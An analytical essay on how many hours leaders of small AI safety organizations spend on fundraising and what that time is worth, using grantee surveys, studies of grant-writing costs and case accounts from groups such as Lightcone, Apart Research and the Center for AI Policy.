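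Charities that apply to foundations report far fewer hours. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a US nonprofit, surveys grantees on behalf of foundations that want feedback. CEP's *The David and Lucile Packard Foundation 2025 Grantee Perception Report* (2026) compares one large foundation with over 60,000 responses about more than 350 funders, collected over more than a decade. At the median funder, grantees spend 15 hours on the proposal and selection process and 6 hours a year on reporting and evaluation. They spend 25 hours in total over the life of the grant.

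The typical foundation proposal takes about two days, compared with two weeks or more for a government one, so Coefficient Giving's estimate of 20 hours looks normal for a foundation. At the average funder, about half of grantees spent under 20 hours on the proposal, but 8% spent 100 or more. In a comparison group of 20 large foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, 14% of grantees spent 100 hours or more.

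CEP also calculates grant dollars per hour, which is the size of the grant divided by all the hours the funder required over the grant's lifetime. The median funder gives $4,000 per hour. A quarter of funders give less than $2,100 and a quarter give more than $8,900. If staff time costs $100 an hour, a grant from the median funder costs 2.5 cents per dollar received, far below the 20 cents that Greenfield thought reasonable for foundation grants.

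The figure is so low partly because CEP asks only organizations that got the money. The time-per-funded-grant rule can correct for this if it is applied only to the hours before the decision, since organizations don't write reports on grants they didn't get. Suppose a proposal takes 15 hours, reporting takes 10 more after an award, and one application in four succeeds. Each grant then takes 60 hours of proposals and 10 of reporting, or 70 in all. Counting the unsuccessful proposals lowers the return on the median grant of $124,000 from about $5,000 an hour to about $1,800.

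British researchers' estimates of what charities spend on all their applications are much higher. According to Civil Society's *Charity sector spends £900m a year applying for grant funding, report finds* (2022), charities with an income of up to £100,000 spend 38% of their grant income on applications. Those with £100,000 to £1 million spend 35%, and larger ones 16%. Civil Society's *Foundations failing to address high grant application costs, say researchers* gives lower figures from a related project: at least 5.6% overall and at least 17.5% for small charities. These are minimums, which may explain part of the difference, but 17.5% and 38% are so far apart that neither deserves much weight alone. In both sets of figures, small charities spend at least twice as much per pound of grant income as larger ones do.

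Funders' habits help explain why. In the 2000s, Project Streamline, a group of eight US associations of grantmakers and nonprofits, surveyed 858 foundations for Jessica Bearman's report *Drowning in Paperwork, Distracted from Purpose*. The report found that 66% of the foundations asked for the same things whatever the size of the grant, and 72% made earlier grantees apply as if they were new. CEP's data from the time showed that the size of a grant was a poor guide to how long it took. One university's staff spent up to six hours on a single question from a small funder because the funder wanted the data in categories the university didn't use.

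Bearman's report suggests thinking in terms of the "net grant", the amount left after the full cost of getting and managing the money. A $10,000 grant that takes 40 hours at $100 an hour is a net grant of $6,000. One nonprofit told the project that it discouraged applications for less than $25,000 for this reason. For many others the cut-off was $5,000.

Foundations have become less demanding since then. *Before and After 2020* (Malmgren, 2023) compared the same 61 US funders before the pandemic and in 2021–2022. The median time spent on a proposal fell from 20 hours to 15, and yearly reporting fell from eight hours to six. Grantees also found the selection process more helpful to their work, so the five hours cut from proposals don't seem to have been useful. However, these funders keep paying for feedback from grantees, and others may have changed less.

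Packard's grantees spent 45 hours per grant in 2004 and 25 in 2025, while the median grant was $200,000 in both years. Grant dollars per hour rose from $3,600 to $8,300, though inflation accounts for a good part of that.

The hours also vary with where the funder is based. Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Partnering for Progress* (2025) reports a median of 55 hours per grant for funders based in Europe and 25 for those in the United States. Only 26 European funders took part, compared with more than 200 American ones. Grantees of the European funders were also less likely to get unrestricted money (18% against 31%), so they may have had more to report on. An AI safety group in London or Berlin that plans on American figures could set aside only about half the hours it needs.

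A new funder probably takes more staff time than an existing one. The Overdeck Family Foundation, an American education funder, found in its own survey that newer grantees spent 69 hours on its processes, while long-standing grantees spent 50. This is only one foundation, and a demanding one, but the gap is plausible because a new grantee has to learn what the foundation wants and the foundation has more questions to ask.

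All the CEP hours come from whoever the foundation has listed as its main contact. If that person is a fundraiser, they may not know how long the director or the scientists spent. The figures cover only what the funder required, so they leave out the months of searching and introductions beforehand.

Most of these numbers may soon be out of date. The three academic surveys predate ChatGPT, and by autumn 2025, 21% of Packard's grantees were using generative AI for fundraising, including grant writing. AI can shorten the drafting, but it won't save much time on calls with a grantmaker, where the director has to do the talking.

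### How much of a leader's year this takes

Hours per application don't show what share of a director's year goes to fundraising. Diary studies of nonprofit directors are hard to find, as are comparable figures for think tanks. The closest figures are for academics. Research Whisperer, a blog for university researchers, cites a 2009 estimate that Australian academics spent 30 to 40 days a year on research council applications. Schweiger's Austrian researchers may spend more. Six applications a year at a median of 13 days each would take 78 days, or 31% of the working year, and over 40% of the researchers worked on more than six. Alliance magazine quotes Sarah Gilbert, who devised the Oxford/AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, as saying that raising funds had been her "main activity for years".

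*Inside the Executive Director Job* (Cornelius, 2011) reports on the largest survey of charity leaders, in which two nonprofits, CompassPoint and the Meyer Foundation, asked more than 3,000 US executive directors how they felt about their time. About 53% said they spent too little time on fundraising, and 16% said too much. These answers seem at odds with the idea that fundraising takes up most of directors' time, but they don't measure hours worked. A director who already spends two days a week on fundraising might still say "too little" if the budget has a gap.

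In the surveyed organizations with 6 to 25 staff, most directors had another senior manager in charge of programs and of finance, but not of fundraising or any other area. Working with government funders was draining for 58% of the directors surveyed, compared with 28% for foundations and 20% for individual donors.

Bearman cites a RAND case study of a nonprofit that spent 44% of its staff time and 11% of its budget complying with funders' requests. Those two figures are hard to reconcile if salaries made up most of the budget, as they usually do, and a single case can't show what is typical of other organizations.

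CEP's figures allow a rough estimate instead. The typical grant in its data covers 4% of the recipient's annual budget and lasts about 2.2 years. A charity funded entirely by such grants would need 25 at a time and would have to win about 11 a year. Meeting the funders' requirements, at 25 hours per grant, would take around 280 hours a year, or 14% of one full-time job. If only one application in four succeeded, the total would be nearly 800 hours, or 40% of a job. Renewals succeed more often than that, so an established charity probably spends somewhere between these two amounts of time.

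A small AI safety institute usually has far fewer grants, each covering much more of its budget. With three two-year grants at 25 hours each, it would spend less than 40 hours a year on forms, calls and reports. That is about one week, so if funders take up a large part of a director's time, most of it must go on things these surveys don't count, such as finding new funders, getting to know them and making unsuccessful applications. For AI safety, the evidence on this uncounted time comes mostly from founders' accounts of their own weeks.

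A director can get better numbers than any of these by keeping a log. Research Whisperer recommends recording the time each part of a first application takes, starting with reading the guidelines. The log should also include introductory calls and failed applications. If an institute spends 30 hours on a grant from its main funder and 150 hours on six new foundations, one of which gives $50,000, that $50,000 took 150 hours to raise, even if the winning application took only 20.

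## What an hour of a director's or researcher's time is worth

An institute that spends 150 hours of its director's time raising $50,000 has done well if an hour is worth $100, because the time then costs $15,000. If an hour is worth more than about $333, the time is worth more than the money raised.

An hour of a director's or senior researcher's time is worth what the organization loses when that person has one hour less for other work. A director can estimate this from the person's pay, the cost of getting someone else to do the work, or the value of the work that doesn't get done. These methods can give very different answers for the same person.

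### Pay, replacement and lost work

Pay is the easiest measure to look up. A researcher who makes $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours earns $75 an hour, and costs the institute $100 an hour if taxes, benefits and office costs add a third. That is a fair price for work the institute could buy more of at the same rate, such as bookkeeping.

Professors seem to value their own time at slightly more than their hourly pay. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey that asked about 4,000 US professors how much salary they would give up for fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up $68 to avoid one hour of these duties. A professor with the survey's median salary of $140,000 and median working week of 48 hours earns about $56 an hour.

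The median professor would give up only 10 cents of salary for another dollar of research funding. At that rate, $68 of salary is worth $680 of funding, so an hour of paperwork would have to bring in about $680 for a typical professor to think it worthwhile. The questions were hypothetical, and the $680 is a poor guide for a director because most professors keep their salary whether or not a grant arrives. A director whose whole payroll depends on grants would probably value a dollar of funding at much closer to a dollar of salary.

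Pay is a worse guide to what an hour is worth when a researcher has turned down a much better offer. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* tracked 42,000 US AI researchers and found that moving from academia to industry raised earnings by 63%, compared with similar people who changed jobs within academia. With the same increase, our $150,000 researcher could earn $244,500 elsewhere, or about $122 an hour. If that researcher left, the institute would have to pay the higher rate or find someone else willing to accept less. Not every safety researcher gives up that much pay. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* found that staff at AI safety organizations are generally well paid, but that pay for equivalent roles varies between organizations of similar size.

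The highest industry salaries are a poor guide to what an hour is worth to a nonprofit. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that AI researchers earn from about $50,000 as postdocs to over $30 million at the top. It argues that small differences in ability can produce gaps this large because a slightly better model reaches nearly a billion users, and because a company can't replace one person's judgment by hiring two researchers who are merely very good. A safety institute may well have the same trouble replacing good judgment, but it doesn't have a billion customers, so a $5 million job offer doesn't make its researcher's time worth $2,500 an hour to the institute.

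Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work, how much money would make up for not getting their preferred candidate. For a senior role, the average answer was $455,278 if they could hire their second choice and $1.45 million if the role stayed empty. For a junior role, the figures were $88,737 and $272,222. By these estimates, hiring the second choice made up about two-thirds of the loss for both roles. But no one fills in for a director who spends a day with donors, so the figures for an empty role are the better comparison.

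It is hard to turn those answers into an hourly rate because the question gave no time period. If $1.45 million covers one year of 2,000 hours, the rate is $725 an hour; if it covers three years, the rate is about $240. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, and the answers typically varied by a factor of a hundred or more. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* discusses similar figures from an earlier survey and suggests that the estimates might simply be wrong. The comparison between roles is probably more reliable. The median respondent valued senior hires four to five times as highly as junior ones, and few nonprofits have pay gaps that wide, so hourly pay probably understates the value of senior people's time the most.

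An hour of someone's time is worth most when other people's work depends on it. Suppose a director spends two hours a week reviewing the plans of four researchers, and this keeps each of them from wasting four hours of a 40-hour week. The reviews save 16 hours of research, worth $1,200 at $75 an hour. Each hour the director spends on them is therefore worth $600, even if the director is also paid $75 an hour.

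However, the value of an hour spent on fundraising depends on how many hours the director has already given up that year, because a sensible director gives up the least useful work first. The first 100 hours of fundraising may replace email and optional conferences, while the next 300 cut into those weekly reviews.

### Costs that a time log misses

A half-hour call can take up much more than half an hour of working time. In *Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule* (2009), the investor Paul Graham argued that managers divide their day into hours, while programmers and writers need at least half a day at a time. A meeting in the middle of the afternoon splits it into two pieces, each too short for hard work. If Graham is right, five donor calls on five different afternoons could take up 20 hours of a researcher's serious work time, while the same calls on one afternoon would take up four. Graham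 grouped his own meetings at the end of the day for this reason. A director whose day already consists of meetings loses less than a senior researcher who joins the call to answer technical questions.

Graham gave no data for his argument. The nearest measurement comes from Microsoft, where a division with thousands of developers cut back meetings and protected blocks of time in late 2025. *EngThrive* (2026) reports that within eight weeks developers gained 2.1 hours of uninterrupted time a week, about twice the gain in a comparison group. They also submitted code changes 13% faster, about four times the comparison group's improvement. But the teams changed several other things at the same time, and more code changes don't necessarily mean better software, let alone better research.

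Laboratory studies of interruptions don't settle the matter either. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found that people needed roughly half a second extra to resume a task. The task was a series of short steps on a computer, and someone halfway through a proof has far more to remember.

Waiting for a funder's decision can also be expensive, even when it takes no extra staff time. If a new researcher's work would be worth $100,000 a year more than they cost, the institute loses about $33,000 by putting off the hire for four months. Nobody seems to have measured how often small research groups delay hiring for this reason.

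There is good evidence on how funding delays affect existing staff, but it comes from university labs. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health renewed, over 20% of which had a gap of more than 30 days before the new money arrived. In labs with only one of the agency's main research grants, a gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of about 40%. The effect was largest for graduate students and postdocs, and the study found no effect for faculty or in labs with several of these grants. Gaps of over 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones, so people seem to leave early. One lab head described a technician who had already started another job when the funding came through.

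Longer grants would make such gaps rarer, but professors put a surprisingly low dollar value on length. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered professors in the same national survey a choice between two hypothetical grants, a short one and a longer one, and asked how small the longer grant could be before they stopped preferring it. On average, they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, when the short grants averaged about $780,000. The $50,000 is for extra time to spend the money, so it doesn't measure what a working hour is worth. It is also hard to apply to a small institute, because more than half the professors had tenure, while a director with six months of runway may care a great deal about another year. Myers and Tham found that the preference for money over length was weaker among people who were more averse to risk or had more trouble raising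 money elsewhere.

The largest hidden cost of a grant may be doing a less useful project to suit the funder. If a funder prefers a $500,000 project that is 20% less useful than the one the director would have chosen, the loss is worth $100,000, or more than 600 hours of the director's time at $150 an hour.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. In another part of their survey, Myers and Tham asked professors how they would change their research if they received a grant of a certain size and length. Realistic changes in the grant's size or length altered the chance of choosing a given strategy, such as taking more risks, by only one or two percentage points. But these professors imagined that they already had the money and could spend it on any research they liked. A director feels the pressure earlier, while writing a proposal that a particular funder has to approve. The funder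 may also be right about which project is better, especially after reading fifty other proposals.

### Would the director have done research instead?

Surveys can't fully show whether less fundraising would lead to more research. Many directors do little research, so fundraising may take nothing from it. Researchers surveyed in *Advancing science or advancing careers?* wished they could spend less time writing grants and more on hands-on research and papers, but they might not use the freed time that way. Almost 80% of the full-time researchers in that survey worked more than 40 hours a week, so some might rest instead.

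People can also make up small amounts of lost time. *EngThrive* reports that when a group of Microsoft developers got two unplanned days off in 2020, they submitted fewer code changes on those days but caught up within two weeks. A director who loses two days to an application might do the same, but catching up on 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, seems much less likely.

The better reply to the skeptic is that fundraising takes time from management, as it did in some of the Urban Institute's case studies. Researchers in the focus groups for *Time, Quality, and Integrity* said that time pressure left them too little time for supervision, mentoring and in-depth analysis. They were academics describing time pressure in general, so we can't tell how much of it came from fundraising. But if a director would otherwise spend those hours supervising four researchers, they could be worth more than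 hours of the director's own research, so the skeptic can be right about research and still undervalue the director's time.

A director can check an estimate of $150 an hour by comparing what they got done in the month before a big deadline with what they do in an ordinary month. If they skipped only a few industry newsletters and a panel discussion, the estimate is too high. If two researchers spent three weeks on an experiment the director would normally have stopped, it is too low.

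### What fundraising gives back

An institute needs a budget and a plan for next year whether or not a funder asks for them, so some of the work in an application isn't extra. If eight hours of a 20-hour application go into a plan the director would have written anyway, the application adds 12 hours of work. If the next funder wants the same plan in a different format, all the time spent reformatting it is extra work.

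Grantmakers can also be useful critics, since they see many projects in the same field and have a reason to look for weak points. But applicants want to hide them, so a director who wants to know whether the main experiment is a mistake may learn more from an hour with a friendly rival than from a month of careful answers to a funder.

Contacts are harder to value. A conversation with a funder that ends in rejection can still lead to a new hire, a collaborator or an introduction to another funder. Directors remember the conversations that did, and probably forget most of those that led nowhere. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) lists the positive side effects of writing proposals among the topics on which researchers still need data. Until those data exist, a director might reasonably allow for the value of contacts by subtracting a few hours from the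 time counted for the first application of the year, and nothing from the fifth.

### Hiring a fundraiser

Suppose an institute hires a fundraiser for $120,000 a year, including benefits, and this frees 600 hours of its leaders' time. If those hours are worth $150 each, they come to $90,000, so the fundraiser must bring in at least $30,000 a year that the institute wouldn't otherwise have raised. In general:

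extra money needed = cost of the hire − (hours freed × value of an hour)

The result depends heavily on two numbers that the director has to guess.

| Leader hours freed | Extra money needed at $75 an hour | At $150 an hour | At $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $97,500 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| 600 | $75,000 | $30,000 | none |

The $90,000 is the value of the leaders' time, which the institute can't spend. If the fundraiser brings in $30,000 more, the institute still has $90,000 less to spend on everything else. It breaks even only if its leaders use the hours they get back to do other work worth $90,000. An institute with little unrestricted funding may therefore be unable to afford a fundraiser who would be worth the money.

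Freeing 600 hours is also optimistic for a small research group. A fundraiser can look for funders, track deadlines, adapt budgets and draft reports. Calls with funders are harder to hand over, because funders use them to judge the founder. A fundraiser who has to check every technical answer with the director may save no time. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* suggests that dividing the labor could reduce the time spent writing grants if people get faster with practice, but it treats this as a question for research. It also notes that little is known about who writes grant applications now.

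The fundraiser may also leave. PHENND's *UnderDeveloped* (2013) describes a survey by CompassPoint and the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund of more than 2,700 executive directors and development directors (the senior staff in charge of fundraising). The survey found high turnover and a shortage of qualified candidates. Many organizations left the job open for at least six months, and some for two years or more, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Firing Your Development Director?*. Half of the top fundraisers in the survey were considering leaving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *51% of Fundraisers Plan to Leave Their Jobs by 2021* reports a later survey in which a similar share planned to leave.

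Counting people who plan to leave may overstate turnover, because many people who think about quitting stay. Nathan and O'Connor point to the job histories of 1,826 fundraisers, who spent an average of 4.5 years in each job, compared with 4.2 years for all US workers at the time. Doyno (2026), in *Fundraising Has a Leadership Turnover Problem. It's Time We Measured It*, cites slightly worse figures from 2022 research. Fundraisers had been in their current jobs for a mean of 3.6 years and a median of two, though their final stays will be longer, and 20% meant to leave within a year. Doyno found no current national data on how long senior fundraisers stay or how long their jobs remain vacant.

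When a fundraiser leaves, an organization can lose donors as well as time. A consultant quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Conquering Turnover With Culture, Flexibility, and Growth Paths* says that donors become suspicious when staff leave and may give less until things settle down. Nathan and O'Connor think a departure should make little difference if the organization keeps good notes, since the donor's main relationship is with the organization. The founder of a small institute therefore has a reason to stay in touch with its largest donors even after hiring a fundraiser.

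Turnover raises the amount the fundraiser in the example has to bring in. If the fundraiser stays two years and the leaders spend 200 hours on recruiting and training, the institute pays $240,000 and saves its leaders a net 1,000 hours, worth $150,000. The fundraiser then has to bring in an extra $45,000 a year instead of $30,000 to cover the difference. The leaders also take the work back as soon as the job is vacant.

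## What leaders of AI safety organizations report

AI safety organizations rarely publish how many hours they spend on fundraising, but their leaders write public appeals for money and, if those fail, explanations of why the organization closed. These accounts describe the months between grants, which funders' surveys leave out.

Most of the people who wrote these accounts were short of money at the time. Someone asking for donations has a reason to blame funders rather than the organization's own work, and a director whose grant arrived on time has little reason to write about it. The accounts therefore probably make fundraising look harder than it is for a typical group. But some people must have applied for a few grants, got nothing and taken other jobs without telling anyone. The dates and dollar amounts are probably reliable, since funders and colleagues could correct them, but the reports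 of how much time fundraising took are mostly impressions.

### Half a year of applications

Coordinal Research was a startup that tried to automate AI safety research. Its founder left a job in machine learning in fall 2024 and joined an incubator. For most of the first half of 2025, he and a cofounder split their time between grant applications and building a demonstration. They worked on applications to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and ARIA, a British government research agency, but received no grant from any of the four.

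The founder, writing in 2026, doesn't give a total for the hours, but he says applicants can't really keep to the time limits funders suggest. At 20 hours each, the figure Coefficient Giving now uses, four applications would take 80 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. Half of two people's working time for six months would be about 1,000 hours. The true figure could be anywhere between these, partly because the demonstration was also an early version of the product, so the time spent on it wasn't only for funders.

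The founder's successful fundraising took much less work. In April 2025 a contact at a shared office reintroduced him to an investor who had turned him down at the incubator. The founder spent about three hours on one email, and the investor invested $125,000 in return for a right to future shares. That is over $40,000 an hour for the email alone, but the investor had already heard both founders pitch.

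The founder now thinks $125,000 was too little. More than half went to computing and contractors, which left at most about $5,200 a month each for two people in the San Francisco Bay Area over six months. He had also been spending $5,000 a month of his own savings while he waited for funders. Over a six-month grant cycle, that would be $30,000, nearly a quarter of what the investor put in.

He concluded that a grant too small for the work may do net harm, because it keeps people trying without letting them finish. The argument makes sense if those people have something better to do. For example, if a small grant keeps two researchers for a year on a project they can't complete, and each could have done work worth $150,000 elsewhere, $300,000 worth of work is lost.

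But a small grant can also pay for the evidence that wins a larger one. In early 2026, Coordinal spent about $30,000 on computing and nearly tripled its average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in a month. The founder wishes he had done this six to ten months earlier, when he still had most of the investor's money. So $125,000 may have been enough for a narrower project than the full research platform he was trying to build.

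He also says he needed 6 to 12 months at a stretch without thinking about fundraising. If renewing a grant takes three months, one two-year grant of the kind Coefficient Giving makes would allow about 21 months. Having several funders can make this harder. If an institute has four two-year grants that end at evenly spaced dates, one comes up for renewal every six months, and the director has a renewal under way half the time. If all four end together, the director gets a long period without renewals, but the institute could lose all four grants at once.

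Coordinal had problems besides fundraising. The founder parted with two cofounders within four months, and AI companies released tools that did much of what his did. A friend who tried the app in February 2026 couldn't work out how to use it. In April, after talks that began in December, Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget because the team had too little research experience. A year without fundraising would have given him more time to build, and perhaps to publish something, but he would still have had to decide what to build.

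### Many funders, but few for the core budget

Apart Research runs weekend research events and helps the most promising participants turn their projects into papers. In a 2025 campaign on Manifund, it asked for $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and run its programs for a year. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months and was due to run out of money in June.

The immediate cause was a refusal by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that had supported Apart before. Apart's leaders had felt confident because they had done better than they promised with their last grant. By their account, the person who evaluated the new application rated it second among all those they handled, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. If that is right, more work on the application wouldn't have changed the result. Apart's leaders did think they should have monitored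 the fund's finances more closely.

Apart had more sources of income than most groups like it. Companies sponsored its events, partners paid for research, and several foundations gave grants for particular projects. On its campaign page, Apart lists this variety as its protection against running out of money. But much of that income was restricted, and Apart depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the general cost of running its programs. One refusal was therefore enough to put most of its staff at risk. To judge how exposed an organization is to losing a funder, a director should count the funders that pay for its core staff separately from the rest.

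Coordinal's founder wanted to do less fundraising, but Apart's leaders concluded that they should have done more. They wanted to meet funders in San Francisco and London more often and tell the AI safety community more about Apart's work. They expected this outreach to take about six months to pay off, and thought donors from outside the field usually take about two years to win over.

The two-year figure is a rule of thumb that Apart had not yet tested. If it is roughly right, a director with 12 months of runway will run out of money before the first such gift arrives. In that case, outside donors can protect an organization only if it starts looking for them while its main grant is secure and its director has the least reason to hurry.

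Apart's leadership also says that AI safety groups do much less fundraising than other nonprofits, many of which have large fundraising teams, and that some fundraisers earn $1.2 million a year. The comparison fits universities and national charities better than small nonprofits, whose directors usually have no senior fundraiser either. AI safety groups may still have had less practice at fundraising, because one large funder supported so much of the field early on.

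Apart Research's campaign started slowly. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a donor asked *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* and pointed out that Manifund campaigns often get $1,000 to $2,000 from regrantors, who have a budget to give away on the site. Apart would have needed 477 gifts of $2,000 to reach its target.

By November 2025, Apart Research had about four full-time staff and was asking for donations again. It had run five research events since June, including one with over 1,000 participants. The earlier campaign and whatever other money Apart found had kept its programs going, but with about half the staff it had budgeted for. Apart also learned for future applications that personal stories from the researchers it had helped mattered to donors, and that it had paid them too little attention.

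### Replacing foundations with individual donors

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers publish and argue, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, explained in a late 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, how it had lost most of its institutional funding. The FTX Future Fund had collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still gave, but Jaan Tallinn expected to pay only half of what it recommended until the amount he withheld reached $1.29 million, because he had already helped Lightcone with a legal settlement.

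Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone could now count on a sixth of its 2022 funding. It had already cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million.

He says the funders left for reasons mostly unrelated to how much good Lightcone does per dollar, such as the risk to Moskovitz's reputation. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly supports this. Rose says Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but he expected the value of extra money to fall faster there than at many other grantees. Lightcone might therefore have lost some of the money even if Good Ventures had stayed.

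A grant can become expensive after it arrives. Lightcone returned about half of the money it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on legal fees, which left about $35 of every $100. The legal defense also took most of Habryka's energy for a year. This is an extreme case that no director could have budgeted for, but it is as much a part of the fundraising burden as the original application.

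Getting to know the grantmakers in a small field can also leave a director with fewer people who are allowed to approve a grant. About half the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, because Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people the fund tends to recruit.

Lightcone turned to individual donors. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. When Habryka wrote the 2024 appeal, Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next year and had $200,000 in the bank, enough for about 24 days. The appeal seems to have worked, since donations over the following year almost exactly matched net spending of $3.1 million. Some of those donations came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another grantmaker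 rather than from individuals.

A year later, Lightcone again had less than a month of runway. In another appeal, almost 15,000 words long, it asked for $2 million to carry on as before and said it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone appears to have survived, since the Lightcone Commons grant round was taking proposals in November 2026.

A 15,000-word appeal can be worth the work. If Lightcone spent 200 hours writing its appeal and answering questions, and the appeal brought in $2 million, it raised $10,000 an hour, compared with the $4,000 an hour that grantees get from the median foundation in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's data. One regular donor commented that they needed far less detail to keep giving. The detail may matter more to people who are considering a large gift and have no staff to investigate for them.

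Small donors create extra work. Lightcone offers T-shirts for gifts over $1,000 and plaques for gifts over $2,000, and it has arranged for donors in Germany and Switzerland to get tax relief. British donors can get it too, but only through an intermediary with a minimum gift of $1,000 and a minimum fee of $250, so the fee takes a quarter of a $1,000 gift. Habryka agreed that small donors needed something better but said he hadn't found a good way to provide it in less than 40 hours.

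At $150 an hour, 40 hours of his time costs $6,000. A new arrangement would recover that in its first year if it brought in a dozen British donors who each gave $500 and wouldn't otherwise have given. If those donors gave every year, it would probably be worth setting up. But a director with less than a month of runway has to raise $2 million first, and $6,000 is 0.3% of that.

The number of donors an organization needs depends mostly on how rich they are. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete* (2015) reports $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. At that average, Lightcone would need more than 830 donors to raise $2 million. MIRI and Lightcone had both spent years writing for an audience that includes many well-paid programmers. A new institute that publishes two technical papers a year has no such audience, so it can't expect an equally good appeal to raise as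 much.

### When money suddenly gets harder to raise

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws from 2023 to 2025 and wasn't mainly a research group. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that during 2024 he had needed about one hour to raise the money for a new employee's first year, and about 80 hours to find and recruit that person. Several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call.

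CAIP's minimum budget was $1.6 million for ten people, or $160,000 each, so in 2024 it raised roughly 40 times as much per hour of fundraising as grantees get from the median foundation. Because money was this easy to raise, it made sense for Green-Lowe to spend his time on hiring.

In 2025 he approached eight funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and all eight turned him down. CAIP's funding fell by more than half. When he published his appeal, CAIP had about $150,000 and was spending $133,000 a month. It still hoped for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that would probably not have arrived before September, and running through June, July and August would have cost about $400,000. CAIP didn't raise enough and closed.

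Green-Lowe writes that none of the eight gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some preferred other opportunities or had lost faith in politics, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. A former employee later gave a fuller explanation, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, that some staff didn't suit their jobs, and that two early team members had left over disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders told this employee that such problems mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy. The employee still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high.

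These accounts are compatible. Funders may have had good reasons but not shared them, leaving the director no chance to fix the problems or answer the criticism. Apart's leaders similarly complained that they often learned of funders' doubts only after a decision, though they felt they had good answers.

The best time for CAIP to look for more funders was 2024, when donors liked it and a call with one took half an hour, but that was also when it seemed to need them least. More donors might have given it a few more months of money, but they might also have all stopped funding it at once, since some relied on what other people said about CAIP.

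Green-Lowe wrote all of CAIP's fundraising applications himself until October 2024, while also drafting model legislation, managing the team and hiring. CAIP then employed a director of development. In his appeal he refused to cut that job, arguing that a professional fundraiser usually raises more than their salary. CAIP's income collapsed soon after the fundraiser arrived, which doesn't support his argument but doesn't disprove it either. A fundraiser can't do much about a bad reputation among a dozen people who talk to each other, and CAIP might have raised even less without one.

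CAIP's legal status also made fundraising harder for it than for most research institutes. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to such groups.

### The few published time figures

Leaders have put numbers on only a handful of tasks.

| Organization | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
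| Center for AI Policy | Raising one employee's salary for a year, in 2024 | about 1 hour |
| Center for AI Policy | Recruiting that employee | about 80 hours |
| Coordinal Research | Writing the email that won over an investor | about 3 hours |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Setting up a better way for small British donors to give | over 40 hours (not done) |
| Formation Research | Legal work, contracts and grant administration, with outside help | about 5% of working time |

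Formation Research is a new organization that studies how people could secretly make an AI system loyal to themselves. Its founder had help from BlueDot Impact and from Impact Ops, which handles administration for nonprofits. Five percent of a 2,000-hour year is 100 hours, but the founder thinks the same work would have taken much more of the year without that help. Making solid progress already took nine months of full-time work. For a one-person organization, paying someone to do the paperwork may therefore save more time than hiring a fundraiser, who would still need the founder on calls.

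All these figures are round numbers from memory or guesswork, and they leave out most of the failures. Suppose Green-Lowe raised ten salaries in ten hours in 2024, then spent 20 hours on each of the eight funders who refused in 2025. His average over the two years would fall from $160,000 an hour to about $9,400. That is still a good return, but it didn't help him meet payroll in June.

### Raising money from a stronger position

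Some AI safety organizations have raised money from several funders without a crisis. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, won over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund.

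At FAR.AI's scale, dealing with five funders takes little staff time relative to the money raised. Even if each had taken 500 hours, far more than surveys of foundation grantees suggest, FAR.AI would have raised $12,000 per hour. A nine-person institute that raised $1 million from the same five funders, at 100 hours each, would raise $2,000 per hour. At $150 an hour, that time would cost $75,000, or 7.5 cents per dollar raised. The institute could afford this, but the work could take up a quarter of its director's year. It is also unclear whether approaching many funders helped FAR.AI do well or whether its success attracted them.

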